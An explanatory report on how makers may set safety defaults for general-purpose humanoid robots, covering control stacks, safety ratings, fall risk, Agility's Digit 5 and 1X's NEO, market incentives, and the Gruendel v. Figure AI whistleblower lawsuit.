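# Whether general-purpose humanoid robots will ship with strict or permissive safety defaults

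## Humanoid robots, safety layers and what a default setting is

A humanoid robot is a robot with arms and a roughly human build, usually on two legs, meant for many tasks in places built for people. Like other powerful machines, it ships with limits on how fast it may move, how hard it may push and how close it may come to a person. Those limits, and the rules on who may change them, are its safety default. A strict default gives up speed, strength or tasks to lower the risk of injury, and is hard to change. A permissive default keeps those capabilities at a higher risk of injury, and is easy to change. It is not yet clear which kind makers will ship in general-purpose humanoids, largely because the robots are reaching people before anyone has finished the rules for them.

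Humanoid robot shipments are still small but rising fast. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that about 2,500 shipped in 2024 and projects around 82,000 for 2026. The industry has typically kept humanoids away from workers. Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, ran every earlier model of its warehouse humanoid, Digit, behind physical barriers. In September 2026 it unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The reason is commercial, since a warehouse cannot take 150 robots if each one needs its own walled enclosure. The Norwegian-American firm 1X plans to put its NEO robot into American homes at the end of 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month, with human operators steering it at first (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota.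 Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*).

The main safety standard for such machines is still a draft. Work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, and a committee at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is reviewing it, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. The standard covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not apply to homes. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that China's industry ministry opened a consultation in December 2026 on plans to write compulsory humanoid standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety. For now, makers choose most of these limits themselves.

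### From a spoken request to the motors

When someone in a kitchen asks a humanoid robot to fetch a cup from the counter, the request passes through several layers of software and hardware before the robot moves. Makers arrange these layers differently, but the American manufacturer Figure has described its arrangement in enough detail to trace the request through them.

The top layer is a language-driven planner, the AI model that turns a request in ordinary language into a sequence of robot actions. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* calls this layer System 2. It uses the scene and the request to produce a series of goals, roughly equivalent to "walk to the counter, pick up the cup, walk back". It passes these goals down as arrays of numbers, so there may be no written plan for a person or a checking program to read.

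The next layer is a learned movement policy, which Figure calls System 1. This neural network combines the goals with images from cameras in the head and palms, touch readings from the fingertips and the positions of the joints. It outputs a target for every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers, 200 times a second. Below it, a balance controller called System 0 converts those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second while keeping the robot upright. This layer has to compensate for the shift in weight when the robot lifts something, which is much larger for a crate than for a cup.

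Humanoid robots used to balance using hand-written code. Figure replaced 109,504 lines of C++ with a neural network of ten million parameters, which it trained in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of human motion. Other companies still use the older methods for some tasks. At Boston Dynamics, a learned policy turns images and language prompts into actions for the whole Atlas robot 30 times a second. But the operators who record training examples steer Atlas through a model predictive controller, a program that repeatedly computes the next movements from a physical model of the robot. Engineers use the term "vision-language-action model" for a network that turns images and words into movement. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest such model in November.

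Training these upper layers can make harmful movements rarer, but it sets no hard limit on them. A safety filter is meant to enforce one by changing or blocking commands between the planner and the motors. If the policy commands the hand to swing towards the cup at two metres a second while a child stands at the counter, the filter can slow the arm, change its path or hold it still. A maker can place the filter above the balance controller, where it changes the joint targets, or below it, where it changes the motor commands. In the lower position, it may block a quick step the robot needs to stay upright.

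The last layer before the motors is the safety-rated controller, a separate computer with a few simple jobs. It reads the emergency-stop button, checks speeds against a limit, and can stop the robot regardless of what the layers above command. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes adding one to Digit to step in when the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. The chip maker NVIDIA sells a robot computer with a safety section on the same module as the part that runs the AI, but physically isolated from it and with its own power, clocks and connections.

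In Figure's design, all three upper layers are learned, while outside assessors usually examine only the controller at the bottom. The filter can run as ordinary code on the main computer, where it is only as dependable as that computer, or on rated hardware, where assessors can hold it to the same standard as the emergency stop. Buyers can't tell which kind of filter a robot has from a brochure's claim that it "slows down near people."

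The line is also less clear than it looks, because a robot has to detect people before it can slow down for them. McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an Agility interview, describes the task as telling a human in the aisle from a stone pillar. Cameras need a trained network for that, and if the network mistakes a crouching child for a box, even an exact speed cap may do nothing. Agility runs human detection for Digit 5 on NVIDIA's module. Experts are still writing ISO/IEC TS 22440, the technical specification on AI in safety functions.

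### What a safety rating measures

Engineers call equipment "safety-rated" only if it has been built and assessed to a functional-safety standard, with a stated limit on the rate of dangerous failures. Functional safety covers protection that depends on equipment acting correctly at the right moment, as when a sensor detects a person and a controller stops the motors. A dangerous failure leaves the equipment unable to provide that protection when somebody needs it.

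Two scales are commonly used for rating safety functions. The general standard IEC 61508 has Safety Integrity Levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, and the machinery standard ISO 13849 has Performance Levels (PL) from a to e. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), written for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, explains that industrial robots typically need PL d, or SIL 2 with hardware that can survive one fault, for the functions that guard against the gravest risks. Both levels mean a probability of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million for each hour of operation. These figures describe random breakdowns. Design mistakes such as software bugs recur whenever the same conditions do, so the standards handle them separately, with requirements for how engineers develop and check the system.

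At the worse end of that range, one robot running day and night would have a dangerous failure every 114 years on average. If 82,000 humanoids each ran for 2,000 hours a year, the same rate would allow about 160 dangerous failures a year in a single safety function. Each failure would hurt someone only if a person depended on the function before anyone found the fault.

Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time would still make 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. Most would be harmless, such as putting a cup on the wrong shelf, but that error rate in the upper layers is far higher than the failure rate of a safety layer. Engineers therefore put the protection in a separate layer instead of relying on the planner.

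A rating applies to one function, not to the whole robot. A PL d emergency stop will reliably halt the motors, but that doesn't help if halting them is itself the hazard. Prather and Keller argue that failures per hour are a poor measure of balance, because a humanoid can fall with every component working, and its chance of recovering depends on its posture and the floor. They look instead to self-driving cars, whose engineers also analyse how a system can fall short when nothing has broken. In 2025 they found no test method for validating a balance function as a safety function.

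### Fences, distance and force

Factories have three established ways of protecting people from robots, and humanoid makers have inherited all of them.

The crudest safety layer is a fence. An industrial arm may move faster and lift more than any person, so it works in a guarded cell and stops if someone opens the gate or crosses a light curtain. The arm can run at full speed inside the fence because no people are inside. A fence is unsuitable for most of what people want from a humanoid, such as handing someone a cup, because the robot has to work within reach of people.

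Speed and separation monitoring replaces the fence with a gap that the robot maintains by keeping its distance and slowing down. The gap must cover the distance that the person and the robot can close before the robot stops. If the robot needs half a second to notice a person and stop, someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres in that time. A robot hand moving at 2 metres a second covers up to another metre, so the robot needs about 1.8 metres of clear space, plus a margin for sensor error. If the hand moves at 0.25 metres a second instead, the 1.8 metres drops to about 0.9. Prather and Keller note that existing standards for mobile robots call for this kind of calculation and set no fixed distance.

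Even 0.9 metres is a lot of space in a kitchen. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, described a deeper problem at a trade show (Tech Briefs, 2025). She argued that wheeled warehouse robots stay safe by avoiding things, whereas humanoids are valuable because they touch them. A rule that halts the robot near every object makes it useless, so the robot has to tell people from objects and treat them differently.

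The remaining method is to limit contact force, so that the robot can touch a person but not hard enough to injure them. Collaborative robot arms, or cobots, work this way. The method only partly suits humanoids, because limiting the force of the hand does not protect someone if the robot falls on them. By Prather and Keller's figures, the average model is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, and all except those made by 1X and Clone have shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. Some of the most attractive jobs, such as helping an old person out of bed, also involve holding people on purpose, which the current collaborative standard does not cover.

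In the industry, cooperative safety means a humanoid's ability to work near people without fences. The person and the robot can share a space but must handle different objects. Wise distinguished this from collaborative safety, which allows them to handle the same object at the same time. In 2025 she counted no humanoids that met even the less demanding cooperative standard. Agility's attempt to meet it, Digit 5, relies mainly on distance. The robot detects people nearby, signals with lights and sounds before it moves, and stops or sits down to avoid a collision.

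Agility's customers have trained staff and known floor plans, which homes lack. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) relays a warning from Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit about children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. Cass adds that humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car makers in the systems they need to learn from failures. iMerit has a commercial interest in this view, but the contrast between homes and warehouses is hard to dispute.

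### Why a legged robot cannot simply switch off

Cutting the power to a fixed robot arm makes it safe. The brakes lock the joints, and the arm stays where it is because its base is bolted to the floor. Engineers call such a machine fail-passive. Its safety-rated controller can respond to any fault in the same way, so it only has to cut the power reliably.

Cutting power to a humanoid stops the motors that keep it balanced. Like a standing person, it stays upright by making constant small corrections at the ankles and hips. Prather and Keller warn that engineers must assume a humanoid with every joint braked and unpowered to be unstable. It topples if its joints lock mid-stride, with its weight ahead of its feet, and slumps if they go loose. Either way, 60 kg or more may land on whatever is below, and they mention pets, toddlers and the elderly. A wide, wheeled base avoids much of this risk,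 and Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than wheeled machines.

Agility's third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot's body, but the robot fell whenever communication between it and the controller broke down. Agility later moved the controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which keeps a machine's motors powered until it has come to rest under control, then cuts the supply. A category 0 stop cuts power at once. Digit's motors stay powered until the robot can halt without falling over, as heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains.

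The drawback is that safety now depends on equipment continuing to work. A protective stop, a halt the machine triggers automatically to prevent harm, needs battery power, working joints and a functioning balance controller for the second or two it lasts, and in a design like Figure's that controller is a neural network. Prather and Keller sketch a scale of possible fault responses. At the bottom, the robot loses power. Further up, it brakes, then curls up to shrink the area it can hit, then surveys its surroundings and moves to a safe position, ideally with reserve power in the joints in case the main supply has failed. At the top, it always works in poses from which it would fall away from people. That last behaviour would be the safest and probably the slowest, since it restricts every movement, not only those during a fault.

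### The five settings of a default

Five settings cover most of what a buyer would want to know about a humanoid's default. The values below are illustrative, not any maker's specification.

| Setting | Strict | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and force caps | Hands held to 0.25 m/s and a light grip when anyone is in the room | Full speed and lifting strength with people present |
| Distance kept from people | Stops when a person comes within 2 m | Keeps working within arm's reach |
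| Tasks refused | Anything hot, sharp or heavy; any lifting of a person | Only requests plainly meant to cause injury |
| Response to a fault | Ends the task, puts down the load and sits | Carries on with the remaining sensors and logs the fault |
| Who may change each setting | The maker, or a trained integrator after a new risk assessment | The owner, through an app |

An integrator is the firm that installs a robot at a site and sets it up for a particular job. Factories nearly always use one, but a family that orders a robot online does not, so the settings the robot ships with may be the only ones a professional ever chooses.

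The settings act at different layers of the control stack. A filter or a rated controller can enforce numerical limits, such as caps and distances, without identifying the task. Refusing a task depends on what the task means. Carrying a cup of cold water and carrying a cup of boiling water involve almost the same joint movements, so a rule against one of them has to act on the request or the scene, in the learned part of the robot, where assessment is weakest. Some rules combine refusal with permission. 周 and 张 report that the planned Chinese standard on humanoid ethics would require a user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact, so the robot would refuse by default unless the user gave permission each time.

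A maker can also be strict on some rows and permissive on others. A robot that ships slow and cautious, but with an unprotected menu for turning the caution off, scores well on the first four rows and badly on the fifth, which governs the rest. The control over the limits need not be a person. NVIDIA describes an automated forklift whose onboard sensors register the walls of a trailer as obstacles, which slows it to a crawl. When fixed cameras show that the loading area is empty, a safety computer suspends the forklift's onboard limits. The limits return if a worker steps in, or if a light fails and the camera picture degrades. The certification body TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept. This default is still strict in the sense that matters here, because the limits relax only under checked conditions and nobody at the site can switch them off for convenience. With looser conditions, the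 same mechanism would be a permissive default, even if it looked strict on paper.

Forecasts of how makers will set these defaults fall into three camps. The first expects humanoids to ship with strict limits, because a maker whose robot injures someone stands to lose more than it could gain from extra speed. The second expects competition to push makers towards permissive limits, because customers pay for work done and will not keep a robot that keeps stopping. The third expects robots to ship with strict limits, which owners, integrators and the makers' own software updates will then relax one by one.

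## The case that makers will ship strict limits

Safety limits usually reduce how much a robot gets done in a day, since it has to slow down near people. Those who expect strict defaults accept this but think makers of humanoids will willingly give up some output. Makers sell a humanoid as a machine that can walk to wherever the work is, which it can't do inside a fence. If customers will let a robot work outside a fence only once it is safe near people, then safety is a large part of what they are buying.

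Agility Robotics has designed its next product around this argument. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder, said in June 2026 that the company had learned from its deployments that "safety is the biggest blocker to adoption" (Demaitre, 2026, *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger*). Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, told McKinsey that humanoids could not roam a warehouse, let alone a home, unless they were cooperatively safe. She added that customers worry most about protecting their limited pool of human workers.

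Fences also take up floor space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, described each enclosure to Claims Journal as a 10-by-20 set of plexiglass walls. If he meant feet, 150 robots would need 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres, not counting aisles. The walls also limit the robots' work. Digit 4, which must stay behind them, is known for stacking plastic bins, whereas Agility wants Digit 5 to load machines, sort parts and inspect items around a plant. A humanoid confined to an enclosure makes little use of its legs and has to compete with an ordinary robot arm bolted to the floor.

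Agility Robotics expects to expand beyond factories, first into hospital and shop stockrooms, where trained staff work, then into places open to the public, and eventually into homes. It describes each market as much larger than the one before and harder to enter without strong evidence of safety. A company with that plan has a reason to keep strict limits on its robots even after they begin working outside fences, because an injury in a warehouse would count against it when it tried to sell to a hospital.

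### Digit 5 outside the fence

Digit 5 is the clearest attempt so far to sell a humanoid on these terms. It stands 1.81 metres tall, weighs 129 kg and can carry 22.7 kg, according to 凤凰网's report on its September 2026 launch, *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). Its battery runs for 90 minutes and recharges in nine, so it can work for more than 20 hours a day.

When Digit 5 detects a person, it can stop, sit down or move out of the way. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, said the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects. Cutting the power is much less dangerous when the robot is sitting, because it has little height left to fall.

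*Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) lists three layers of protection in the robot: detection of people, warning lights and sounds, and an independent safety controller. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, the earlier Digit's controller already provided safety functions that met Performance Level d, and its devices communicated over a safety-rated link. The main change in Digit 5 is that the robot itself detects people.

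Agility has since added safety equipment outside the robot. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility's partner FORT Robotics supplies a handheld pendant that lets a manager stop a robot immediately, and systems that give Digit information from beyond its own sensors. Outside sensors could help at a blind corner, where the robot's own cameras detect a person only at the last moment.

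Digit 5's reaction to people is strict, since the robot gives up work to avoid contact. Its overall default is harder to judge because the launch accounts from Koetsier and Claims Journal don't give the distance at which the robot reacts, a speed cap near people, or who may change either one.

### What Agility has shown and what it has promised

Agility told Claims Journal that it operates at nine customer sites, including ones run by Schaeffler, GXO and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm, and that its robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours. Earlier models worked all of those hours behind barriers. This record is good evidence that Digit can carry bins day after day in a real plant, but it provides very little evidence of how Digit 5 will behave when a person steps in front of it.

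Even without that difference, 65,000 hours would be too few to establish a safety rating. If a fleet runs for *n* hours with no dangerous failure, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on its dangerous failure rate at about 3/*n* an hour, with 95% confidence. For 65,000 hours, that limit is about 46 failures per million hours, while Performance Level d allows no more than one. A fleet would need to run for about three million hours without a dangerous failure to show through use alone that it meets that level. A warehouse with 150 robots working 20 hours a day would take about two years and nine months to run that many hours.

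Engineers establish safety ratings mainly by analysing and testing the design, so an outside assessor's verdict matters a great deal. NVIDIA reports that TÜV Rheinland is assessing whether IGX Thor, the computer Digit 5 uses to detect people, is ready for certification. A favourable result would cover only the computer, not the legs, the stopping behaviour or the whole robot. Claims Journal's launch report mentions no certificate for Digit 5 itself. In Technology Magazine's *New NVIDIA Halos Tech Secures Agility Humanoid Robots*, Johnson calls for safety "validated across the entire system", which would require more than a certified computer.

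Agility's delivery date has also slipped. In a March 2026 press release, the company said it was on track to deliver the first cooperatively safe humanoid that year. It unveiled the robot in September, but Koetsier reports that early access begins in mid-2027 and wider availability late that year. A supporter of the strict view could fairly argue that a careful company would rather be late than ship too early. But the delay could also mean that Agility marketed the robot for a date its engineers could not meet, and the company has not published enough to settle which explanation is right.

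Digit 5 differs from the robot Johnson described to McKinsey. She said then that Agility had already solved cooperative safety, and that the next Digit would be a little heavier than the current 160-pound model and lift about twice as much. Digit 5 weighs 284 pounds and lifts about 40% more. The first Digit that Agility wants to use outside a fence is by far the heaviest, so its safety depends even more on detecting people in time.

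Agility's order book is the best evidence that customers want such a robot. The company reports about $300 million in multi-year orders for Digit 5, against revenue of about $1.8 million in 2025. Demaitre reported the $300 million figure in June, before the launch, and noted that the orders depend on contractual milestones, but did not list them. If the milestones include an independent safety assessment, customers won't pay until the robot has been shown to be safe, which would strongly support the strict view. If they concern delivery dates or bins moved per hour, the orders mostly show demand for labour.

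### NEO and the advantage of a light body

1X has addressed the problem through the design of the robot's body. It opened orders for NEO in October 2025 and listed the robot's weight as 66 pounds (30 kg), less than a quarter of Digit 5's. NEO has a soft polymer body under a knitted suit. Its motors move the joints by pulling on tendons, somewhat as muscles do, whereas most robots have a gearbox at each joint.

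The choice of drive matters because a gearbox can make an arm much harder to push away than its weight suggests. If the gearbox slows the motor by a factor of *N*, a person who stops the arm also has to stop the motor's spinning rotor, whose inertia the gearing multiplies by *N*². That multiplier is 10,000 for a gear ratio of 100, but only 100 for a ratio of 10. Designers who use tendons usually pair them with strong motors and low ratios, so that the arm gives way when it bumps into someone.

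Weight matters even more in a fall. The figures below are simple calculations from the two robots' stated weights and assume each robot's centre of mass drops 0.8 metres.

| | NEO | Digit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 30 kg | 129 kg |
| Energy of motion at 1 m/s | 15 joules | 65 joules |
| Energy released in a fall | about 235 joules | about 1,010 joules |
| Speed at which it carries 15 joules | 1 m/s | 0.48 m/s |

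The last row shows why safety built into hardware is harder to loosen than a software cap. Digit 5 could carry as little energy as NEO if its software limited it to 0.48 metres a second, but anyone with the right access could undo that protection by changing one number. Removing NEO's advantage would require rebuilding the robot. Someone could make NEO move faster, if its motors allowed, but it would fall no harder than before.

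A light, soft body also protects people if the camera fails to spot a child, the software crashes or the battery runs flat.

Hardware alone cannot provide all the protection a home needs. 1X advertised that NEO could lift 154 pounds and carry 55. Carrying 55 pounds nearly doubles the robot's moving mass. A machine that can lift 154 pounds may also be able to crush a hand unless software limits its grip. And a light robot that spills a pan of boiling water can scald someone as badly as a heavy one can.

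1X dealt with some of these risks by ruling out tasks. Around the launch, it said NEO would not pick up anything hot, heavy or sharp. This is a strict default, but unlike low weight, it isn't built into the robot's body. NEO is physically able to pick up a kitchen knife, so the rule depends on software or a person recognising the knife. 1X could relax the rule without changing the hardware, and customers will presumably ask it to, since cooking involves hot, heavy and sharp objects.

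For now, that person may be one of 1X's remote operators. Someone watching through the robot's cameras can recognise a boiling pan or a sleeping baby without special training data. But an operator sees the room after a network delay and can lose the connection, so they can't replace a safety-rated stop. The protection is also probably temporary, because operators cost money for every hour they work and 1X eventually wants NEO to do chores by itself.

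At launch, 1X also described settings that let owners choose when an operator may connect, which parts of the home are off limits and whether the operator's view blurs people. These settings mostly protect privacy, and using them restricts the robot further, unlike a control that raises its speed or strength.

1X planned the first home deliveries of NEO for the end of 2026, so the robot has no long record of use by ordinary families. In late November, *The 9 absolute weirdest robots on planet Earth right now* (Taylor, 2026) still described NEO doing every household task as a hope for "one day". NEO's weight is known, but no one yet knows how well its software limits will withstand pressure from impatient owners.

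### Designing for the worst case

Some makers argue for strict limits on engineering as well as commercial grounds. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, who runs the Italian company Generative Bionics, distinguishes a machine that is clever on average from one that is safe in the worst case. Better training mostly improves the average, while a cap on speed or force limits the harm even from movements that nobody foresaw.

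A sprint at the World Humanoid Robot Games in China illustrates Pucci's distinction. Taylor reports that one robot beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record by two tenths of a second, then ran at full speed into a padded wall because nobody had programmed it to stop. It was the best robot in the race, but it would have been dangerous to anyone in its way in a corridor.

Generative Bionics has tried to build the principle into its Gene.01 humanoid. The robot has a skin of sensors that detect force, pressure, contact, temperature and nearby objects, along with a separate safety-critical control system. The skin can detect a person the cameras miss, such as someone standing close behind the robot. The contact sensors respond only after a touch, so they can limit how long and how hard the robot pushes but cannot prevent the first impact.

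Other makers have made similar promises. When Apptronik, a Texas company, introduced its Apollo humanoid in 2023, it said force control would let the robot work around people more like a cobot than a traditional industrial robot. Such promises are easier to make before a robot has to do paid work. Generative Bionics plans its first tests in a working shipyard for early 2027 and a commercial launch between 2028 and 2030, so it has not yet faced complaints from customers that Gene.01 is too slow.

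### Safe enough is not the same as strict

The commercial argument only gives makers a reason to make robots safe enough to work without a fence, which may be much less safe than they could make them. Suppose, for illustration, that a fenced robot works at full speed but suits only 10 jobs at a site. With limits just strict enough for the customer to remove the fence, it works at 80% of full speed but suits 30 jobs, so it does the work of 24 full-speed robots, up from 10. If the maker tightens the limits further and speed drops to 60%, the total falls to 18. A maker that cares only about sales will stop tightening the limits once the customer can remove the fence.

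Strictness then depends on who decides when that point has arrived. If a customer's safety manager insists on a safety-rated stop, a generous distance and an independent assessment, the result will be strict by any ordinary standard, but it may not be if a good demonstration is enough to satisfy the manager. Makers may leave some extra safety margin at first because they don't know exactly what customers will demand, but they have little commercial reason to keep it once they find out.

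Makers can also profit from claiming to be safe, whether or not they are. Agility Robotics offers a free e-book on its road to the "industry's first safety rated humanoid robot". When it announced its agreement with Toyota's Canadian plants, it promised to be the first company to deliver a cooperatively safe humanoid. It is also going public in a deal that values it at $2.5 billion, and investors will read the same claims as customers. The claims may be true, but they are weak evidence of how the robot will ship, because a maker planning looser limits would have the same incentive to make them.

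Choices that require a maker to give something up are better evidence. Agility kept every deployed Digit behind barriers, giving up work the robots could have done outside them. Yet Johnson told McKinsey that every humanoid had to work behind barriers at the time, so Agility may have had little choice. NEO's low weight is more convincing, because 1X chose it before any rule required it and anyone can check it by weighing the robot.

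Buyers also have reasons to want looser limits. Ticong (2026), in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*, reports that Agility's executives are betting that longer hours will give customers more work from each machine. Customers want the safety fence gone for much the same reason. Once it is gone, they will see each unnecessary stop as another obstacle to getting the work done, and a cheaper rival may sell a robot with fewer such stops.

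The argument is weakest for homes. A warehouse operator has safety staff, a duty to its workers and a barrier it can refuse to take down. A family buying a robot has none of these, and will probably judge it by whether it can empty the dishwasher. Diez believes "that the path to getting to the home is through industry", in which case home robots might inherit limits that demanding industrial customers had already tested. But 1X is going straight into homes. Companies that do so will ship strict limits only if they choose to, or if a regulator or an insurer makes them.

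## The case that competition will favour permissive limits

If two humanoids cost the same and customers can't tell which is more likely to hurt someone, the one that gets more work done will probably sell better. People who expect permissive defaults think this pressure will outweigh the commercial reasons for caution, even at companies whose engineers would prefer tighter limits.

The argument that competition will favour permissive limits has three steps. Buyers can compare speed, strength and price before they pay, but not the risk of injury. Investors reward companies that release early, which leaves less time for safety work. A careful maker then loses sales to a less careful one, and has to loosen its limits or leave the market. Each step holds only under certain conditions, which differ between factories, homes and laboratories.

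### Buyers cannot see the risk of injury

A buyer can time a robot carrying a crate across a room, but serious injuries are too rare to show up in such a trial. Suppose, for illustration, that a strict robot seriously injures someone once in 10,000 years of operation and a permissive one three times as often. A warehouse that runs 50 robots for two years should expect 0.01 serious injuries with the strict model and 0.03 with the permissive one. It will almost certainly have none with either model, but the permissive robots will move more crates.

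George Akerlof described a similar problem in a 1970 paper on used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay extra for the good one, so owners of good cars stop selling them. A humanoid's maker, unlike a car's owner, may not know how dangerous its product is. Even with 10,000 robots in the field, the strict model would average one injury a year and the permissive one three, a difference the maker could easily mistake for luck.

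This step holds only if buyers have no substitute for experience, which is more true of most families than of a large manufacturer with its own safety engineers.

A public record of accidents would help, but what exists so far is largely video clips. In February 2025 an H1, a full-size humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree, lurched towards spectators at a festival in China before its handlers pulled it back. In a video from that May, another H1 hanging from a small crane thrashed its arms and legs while people nearby tried to get clear. A third H1 did much the same in July, and its American owner blamed a balance program that was running while the robot's feet were off the ground. Such a program keeps the robot balanced by pushing with its feet, and if the pushes don't move the body, it may command larger and larger corrections. In December 2025 a smaller Unitree robot, the G1, was copying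 the movements of a man in a motion-capture suit when it kicked him in the groin.

Nobody in these clips appears to have been seriously injured. A buyer can't calculate an accident rate from them without knowing how many hours similar robots ran without incident. Unitree made the robot in all four, but that may only be because it sells many robots to people who film them. Near misses inside a company's laboratory are even harder to learn about, and the best-known one became public through a lawsuit.

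### Investors and the race to release

Releasing a robot early can give its maker experience as well as money. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which robots working in factories and warehouses generate operating experience that improves the next design. A maker that spends an extra year on safety assessment would start collecting that experience a year later than its rivals.

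Investors have also valued some makers on the expectation of sales far above what they have achieved. Figure was worth $39 billion in its September 2025 funding round, 15 times its value in early 2024. Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture* (2025) reports that the company aims to have 200,000 robots in use by 2029, with revenue of more than $9 billion. The consultancy Omdia estimated that Figure, like Tesla and Agility, shipped between 150 and 500 robots in 2025, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*. Figure's 2029 goal is 400 times the top of that range.

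The second step in the argument for loose limits holds only if investors either don't ask about safety or can't verify the answer. A lawsuit against Figure contains the most detailed allegations so far about how this happens in practice.

### Gruendel v. Figure AI

Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports Robert Gruendel's claim that Figure rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly. He also claims that the company fired him days after he raised concerns with executives. Figure denies his account. Gruendel, who had worked on safety at Amazon, became Figure's principal robotic safety engineer in October 2024. In January 2025 the company announced a centre for humanoid safety with him at its head. It dismissed him on 2 September 2025, and he sued in a federal court in California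 on 21 November.

Gruendel alleges that he ran impact tests on the company's Figure 02 robot and measured blows at 20 times the threshold of pain. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* reports that Gruendel put the force at more than twice that needed to fracture an adult skull. He also describes a malfunction in which a robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in the stainless-steel door. According to Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the complaint also alleges that one robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head and that employees stood close to robots without the required barriers or training.

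The complaint also concerns money. Gruendel had drawn up a safety roadmap and presented it to two prospective investors. He says that it contributed to their decision to invest, and that Figure "gutted" it in the month the funding round closed. Ngo (2025) reports in *Engineer says he was fired* that Gruendel had advised the company's leaders against cutting it. His lawyers wrote that the downgrade "could be interpreted as fraudulent", according to a CNBC article that Newsio reposted. Kalil also reports an allegation that executives blocked several protective measures because they would make the robot look less impressive to investors.

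Gruendel also alleges that Figure stopped trying to certify the robot's emergency stop. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), by the French law firm DDG, notes that he had recommended keeping a certified stop, and that his last detailed warnings covered both the robot's force and the end of certification work. No outside assessor has checked how often an uncertified stop button would fail, though it may work well. Gruendel says that in August 2025 he found that Figure had removed another safety feature from Figure 02 because the company's chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, disliked how it looked.

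By then, Gruendel says, his safety meetings with the chief executive, Brett Adcock, had gone from weekly to quarterly. He claims that Figure dismissed him a few weeks after a raise and a favourable review, and gave "change in business direction" as the reason.

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and called his allegations "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel had publicly praised the company's "safety-forward approach" in June 2025, although he was writing mainly about its battery and still worked there. In October, after he had left, Figure introduced Figure 03, a robot for household chores with soft textile coverings and foam over places that might pinch a hand. These features would make a light bump less harmful, but they do not affect whether the emergency stop is certified. No court had ruled on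 the allegations when the lawsuit was reported in November and December 2025.

A verdict may not settle how dangerous the robots were. The main California law that Gruendel relies on protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, so he could win even if his estimate of the force was wrong. Another provision presumes retaliation when an employer fires someone within 90 days of a safety complaint. Figure could rebut that presumption by proving poor performance, which would reveal little about whether its robots could fracture a skull.

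The impact tests are also weaker evidence about defaults than they sound. They measured what Figure 02 could do, and any machine strong enough to be useful in a factory can probably hurt someone badly. The allegations about the emergency stop and the roadmap are more relevant because they concern protection that Figure had planned and that Gruendel says it later cut back.

If he is right about the roadmap, the second step of the competition argument needs correcting. The investors did care about safety, at least enough for a good plan to help win their money, but they had much less power to enforce the plan once they had paid. Investors who release money in stages, each tied to an independent assessment, would have more of that power.

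### When a careful maker loses sales

The third step can hold even if no one is reckless. Suppose looser limits let a robot do 10% more work. If a year of its work is worth $20,000, the customer gains $2,000 a year. At the invented injury rates from the warehouse example, the looser limits also cause two extra serious injuries a year for every 10,000 robots, or $200 per robot if each injury costs $1 million. The maker could pay the full cost of every injury, charge the customer for it, and still offer a better deal than a rival with strict limits. The two deals would be equally good only if each injury cost $10 million.

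This sum leaves out the risk that one bad accident could end the company. In October 2023 a car run by the self-driving company Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. A humanoid maker that expected a similar outcome would count far more than $1 million against looser limits. But Cruise needed a state permit to run its cars, and most humanoid makers need no equivalent. A notorious accident might also put customers off every humanoid, in which case a careful maker would lose sales because of its rival's mistake.

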